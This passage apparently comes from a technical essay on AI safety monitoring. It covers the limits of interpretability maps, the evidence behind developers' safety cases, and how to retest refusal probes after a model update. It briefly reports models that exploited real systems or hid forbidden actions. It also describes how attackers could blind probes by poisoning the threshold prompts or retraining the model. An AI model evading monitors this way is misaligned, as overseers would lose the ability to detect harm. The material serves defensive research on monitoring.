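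Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on the indirect object identification task, in which a model predicts who receives an object. The algorithm they tried to match to the models had one intermediate step, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia transformers with random weights, including the smallest, with 31 million parameters. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complicated map scored nearly 100 percent from the start of training.

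A safety claim could fail in the same way, because a developer using a flexible enough map might appear to show that an untrained model has a harm estimate that governs refusal. This is less of a problem for the studies of recurrent models because they mostly used rotations or other linear maps. Zeng and colleagues also checked that the linear map alone could not explain their successful transplants of an Address block from Qwen3.5 into Granite 4.0.

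Limiting researchers to linear maps would avoid the theorem, but a linear map could miss concepts that networks store in non-linear ways, and there is strong evidence that some concepts are stored this way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. They describe this as a new version of an old dispute about whether a complex probe finds information or creates it.

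The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues call such a map a form of extreme overfitting. In their experiments, none of the maps matched a third algorithm, which starts by copying the first object. Accuracy stayed near 50 percent, and they think the maps were too small. But requiring a map to work on new examples does not solve the problem, because the near-perfect scores for untrained language models came from examples held out from the maps' training.

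The complexity of the map can still be informative. As training progressed, simpler maps became sufficient, and the linear map's accuracy on the 410-million-parameter model rose roughly along with the model's own. Researchers could report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity, or compare a trained model with an untrained copy, much as they did in the dispute over probes. A score of 98 percent on both models would be little evidence of what training produced. The claim would be much stronger if a linear map scored 95 percent on the trained model and 50 percent on the untrained one. Developers should choose the type of map before seeing the results, because otherwise they could easily keep adding complexity until the claim appears true.

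### What current safety claims rest on

Developers' published safety arguments depend much less on mechanisms than this debate might suggest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, none of which refers to a circuit or component. They include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The support for the claim about unknown misalignment includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of the actual training process and an assessment of the models' alignment.

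Claims about missing capabilities and outside safeguards do not fit any of the three forms above. They could be true even if the developer knew nothing about why a model behaves well. Anthropic also lists the possibility that misalignment appears only in certain contexts and is harder to find than expected, which is the rare-trigger problem.

The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied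 only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but METR says Anthropic made no redactions and the conclusions did not change.

If METR is right, the argument will weaken as models become more capable, even if their architecture stays the same. The developer would then need better evidence about how the models behave or what happens inside them.

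Outsiders may find such arguments hard to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims that others can clearly verify or disprove. She adds that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the models to do well on them. Anthropic's numbered claims are more structured than most, but it is hard to say what observation would disprove a claim that harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. A functional claim with a stated range of inputs and a planned test would be easier to check.

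Interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete mechanistic accounts. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That team had mainly aimed to break models down into understandable components and explain how these interact. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research into what models "think" at higher levels of description.

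Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Investigators increasingly need to know why a model misbehaved, including in cases where Claude models exploited real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Written reasoning may become less useful for this because newer models can do more without it. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate activations into text have progressed faster. One is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in May. These tools describe what an activation represents without first identifying the components that produced it.

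These changes reflect a judgement about which research will help soonest, and do not prove that mechanistic accounts are impossible. They suggest that near-term safety claims will rely mainly on behaviour and functional descriptions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly defines monitorability broadly, as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The primer warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but the interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

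## What must be tested again when the architecture changes?

Suppose a team has trained a probe on Kimi K3 to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and now wants to use it on K3.1 Pro. Raschka reports that K3.1 Pro keeps K3's 69 recurrent layers and replaces the other 24 with sparse attention.

A probe on K3's recurrent layers also needs retesting when the attention layers are replaced. K3 has an attention layer after every third recurrent layer, so only the first three recurrent layers come before all the replaced layers. The other 66 receive input that has already passed through a new kind of layer, and further training may have changed their weights too.

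### How well do old probes survive an update?

Research on smaller changes suggests that the team should not reuse the probe without testing it again. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained four kinds of probe on two small transformers, then updated the models but not the probes. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2 percent of tests. Light fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 percent of tests, depending on the method. Probes for private information were the most fragile and probes for refusal the least. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUROC, so most of the information was still there but along a different direction.

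A probe can also keep nearly the same AUROC after a model update but raise far more false alarms at the same threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds that flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts, then left the probes and thresholds unchanged across 16 public model updates. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. The false alarm rate rose most, from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, between the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B.

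The probe failed in the other direction only once, when the chat version was updated from v0.1 to v0.2. False alarms almost disappeared, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe detected fell from 73.8 to 36.5 percent. This update also removed a limit on how far back attention could reach, which makes it the closest of these cases to K3.1 Pro. Removing the limit probably does not fully explain the change, because removing it from the base model left the false alarm rate almost unchanged on a different set of prompts. None of the updates replaced one type of layer with another.

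### The retest in order

| Step | What the team can carry over | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| State the functional claim | The wording and the planned tests | The claim covers inputs that the tests leave out |
| Find the readout site | A list of candidate sites | Another site separates the prompts much better |
| Re-estimate the direction | Labelled prompts and training code | The old direction ranks prompts worse than a new one |
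| Control for surface wording | Matched pairs of prompts | A classifier that uses only the wording does as well |
| Test use | The deletion test and its random control | Refusals do not fall, or fall as much with a random direction |
| Set the threshold | Stored harmless prompts and the target rate | False alarms miss the target even if AUROC is unchanged |
| Check against behaviour | Test requests and judging rules | Harmful answers follow low scores |

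The team might claim that, in texts of up to 200,000 tokens, requests for cyberattacks activate an internal state in K3.1 Pro that leads to refusal. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the new attention layers can still select every token, so a team that tested only short prompts could miss the effects of the new design. It should test several lengths, with the harmful request near the beginning, middle and end.

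*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* recommends finding the readout site by comparing write sites on a small set of harmful and harmless prompts and choosing layers by accuracy on new examples. Reusing one model's layers and steering strength on another failed. The best layer's relative depth also varies between models. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) selected layer 26 of 32 in one Llama model and layer 78 of 80 in its larger sibling. K3.1 Pro has as many layers as K3, so the layer used for K3 is a reasonable candidate, but the team should also test other layers and the recurrent state.

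There are two ways to obtain a new direction. If the team still has its labelled prompts, it can train a new probe. Otherwise, it can run the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fit a map A from the new activations to the old ones, which lets it keep the old probe:

score = w · (A h_new) + b

In Duan's main repair test, such maps repaired all 111 probes that needed it. But Duan judged repairs by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the probe's alarm threshold. When Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map with the old threshold, one left the false alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test, and the other did so in about half of the tests.

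Maps can also transfer a direction between models of different sizes. Oozeer and colleagues did this for safety interventions in 2025, according to Bonás and colleagues, who extended the method to unsafe tool calls, such as filtering job applicants by neighbourhood. Bonás and colleagues fitted the maps on harmless prompts only, but needed activations from both models.

In the hybrid Qwen3.5-27B, a direction mapped from the 9B model raised the rate of unsafe calls by 76 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-70B, a direction mapped from the 8B model raised it by 27.5 points, but a control direction built from shuffled labels raised it by 46.5. A large change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the map carried over the intended signal, and the team needs a shuffled-label control as well as a random direction.

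The matched prompts for the wording control are ordinary text, so they carry over unchanged, but the standard text that the software puts around each prompt may change. After one update introduced a chat template, Shire and Kim's probe flagged harmless but alarming-sounding prompts about ten times as often. They could not tell how much of the increase came from the template and how much from the new weights. A team can separate the two effects by running the new model with the old template and then the new one, if the model accepts both.

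The test of use is needed only if the team claims that the signal leads to refusal. To run it, the team deletes every readable copy of the signal and checks whether the model refuses less often. A monitor that only has to detect requests does not need this test.

The final check compares scores with what the model does, so it depends on who judges the answers. In the study of refusal in Falcon-Mamba, two human raters agreed with the automated judge 94.8 percent of the time. Two of the judges that Bonás and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-70B disagreed on 59 percent of 952 possible violations, and the measured benefit of steering ranged from 12 to 39 percentage points depending on the judge. Because a change of judge could look like a change in the model, the team should use the same judge for K3 and K3.1 Pro and have people check a sample from each.

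### Why a small shift matters when harm is rare

Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and the probe catches 90 percent of harmful prompts and flags 5 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are harmless. The probe raises 90 true alarms and 4,995 false ones:

share of alarms that are real = 90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8 percent

Now suppose that the new model moves every score up or down by half a standard deviation, and the team keeps the old threshold. If the scores of harmless and harmful prompts follow bell curves of equal width, the results are:

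| Shift in all scores | Harmful prompts caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are real | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 0.98 |
| Up | 96 | About 12,600 | 0.8% | 0.98 |
| Down | 78 | About 1,600 | 4.7% | 0.98 |

The upward shift gives reviewers two and a half times as many alarms to read. The downward shift is easier to overlook because reviewers get fewer alarms and a larger share of them are real, but the probe misses 22 harmful prompts instead of 10. AUROC stays the same in all three cases because the order of the scores does not change.

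The team can correct the false alarm rate without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and setting the threshold so that the intended share of them scores above it. In Shire and Kim's first nine tests, doing this with 1,000 prompts brought the rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target on average. Resetting the threshold does not restore detection, which the team has to measure separately on harmful prompts.

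With a 1 percent target, the threshold also depends on about ten of the 1,000 stored prompts, so anyone who can add to the set can exploit this. When Shire and Kim replaced ten harmless prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the threshold rose so high that the probe caught less than 2 percent of harmful prompts.

Small tests leave a lot of room for error. If the probe catches all 100 harmful prompts in a test, the highest miss rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies:

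(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03

The probe could still miss up to about 3 percent of similar prompts. To lower this limit to 0.1 percent, the team would need to test the probe on about 3,000 harmful prompts without a miss. If 1 in 1,000 prompts in ordinary traffic is harmful, the team would have to search about 3 million prompts to find that many. Teams therefore usually write or generate harmful prompts, which may differ from those that real attackers use.

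### Probes in production and long texts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes for cyberattack requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. Their findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

Long texts were the hardest problem. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99 percent of attacks in them, because a short harmful request hardly affects the average. If 100 tokens score 10 and another 99,900 score −1, the average is about −0.99. Using the highest token score instead finds the request, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues preferred a probe that takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

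| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed (%) | Harmless long texts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole text | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Highest scores | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Learned weights, trained on long texts | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The researchers trained the first three probes without long texts. Including long texts raised the cost of training 22-fold. Even the preferred probe missed 26 percent of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and 42 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

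On K3.1 Pro, the probe could also miss a request in a long text because a recurrent layer overwrote the request or the sparse attention did not select it. The team can investigate by reading the probe at both the request and the end of the text. If the score is high only at the request, the signal did not reach the end in a form the probe can read, so the averaging method is not the problem.

Developers can reduce false alarms by passing doubtful cases to a slower monitor. Probes suit the first stage because they reuse activations the model has already computed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al.) reports that they use six orders of magnitude less computation than language-model monitors. Suppose a second monitor reviews the 5,085 alarms from the earlier example, and it also catches 90 percent of harmful prompts and flags 5 percent of harmless ones.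 If its errors were independent of the probe's, 81 true alarms and about 250 false ones would remain, so about a quarter of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice, both monitors are likely to misclassify the same prompts.

Kramár and colleagues sent only uncertain cases, about 8 percent of prompts, to the second monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty in this result was large. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that contains both stages and calculates more complex terms only when its simple linear score is unclear. Both designs use cut-offs to decide which cases are uncertain, and the team would need to reset these for K3.1 Pro along with the main threshold.

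### The cost of recording recurrent states

Reading the recurrent state while serving users is much harder than reading one layer's residual stream. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, for 3 billion tokens. The compressed data took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token.

By SGLang's estimate, K3's whole recurrent state takes up 54 megabytes per processor, so saving it after every token of a 1,000-token answer would produce about 54 gigabytes on each processor. One recurrent layer's share of the state is about 0.8 megabytes, still about 70 times as much per token as Goodfire stored.

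A monitor could avoid most of this by calculating the probe's score on the processor and saving only the score. It could also read the state at only a few points, such as the end of each user message. But the developer would have to build either method into software designed for speed. Goodfire recorded activations only from finished texts, which the model can process many tokens at a time. It also did not use a common technique for speeding up generation, in which the server replays a prerecorded sequence of operations, because the technique makes it harder to extract activations selectively. A live monitor has to work during generation, when that technique matters most.

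### What outside evaluators need

Outside evaluators can repeat only the steps that their access allows.

| Access | What evaluators can test |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | Behaviour |
| The probe's scores as well | Detection, false alarms and the threshold |
| The model's activations | The readout site, the direction and the wording control |
| The weights, or a way to alter activations | Whether the model uses the signal |

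K3.1 Pro's weights are public, so evaluators with enough hardware could run every test. For a closed model, the developer would have to provide activations or run the evaluators' code. Evaluators also need the version that users get, because developers may serve a model at lower precision or after extra fine-tuning.

To interpret their measurements, evaluators need to know the type and position of each layer, where its output joins the residual stream, the template around each prompt and, for a looped model, the number of passes. Without such details, their software might silently skip the recurrent layers, as happened with the first activation oracle on a hybrid model.

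Finally, evaluators need test prompts that the developer has not seen. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls a model update and trains the model so that the probe misses one category of harm. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five training runs, while AUROC and the estimated false alarm rate still looked normal. A separate set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category exposed every successful attack. They designed this check after the attacks, and no attacker had a chance to adapt to it. The check protects only the categories it covers, and only as long as the prompts stay secret.
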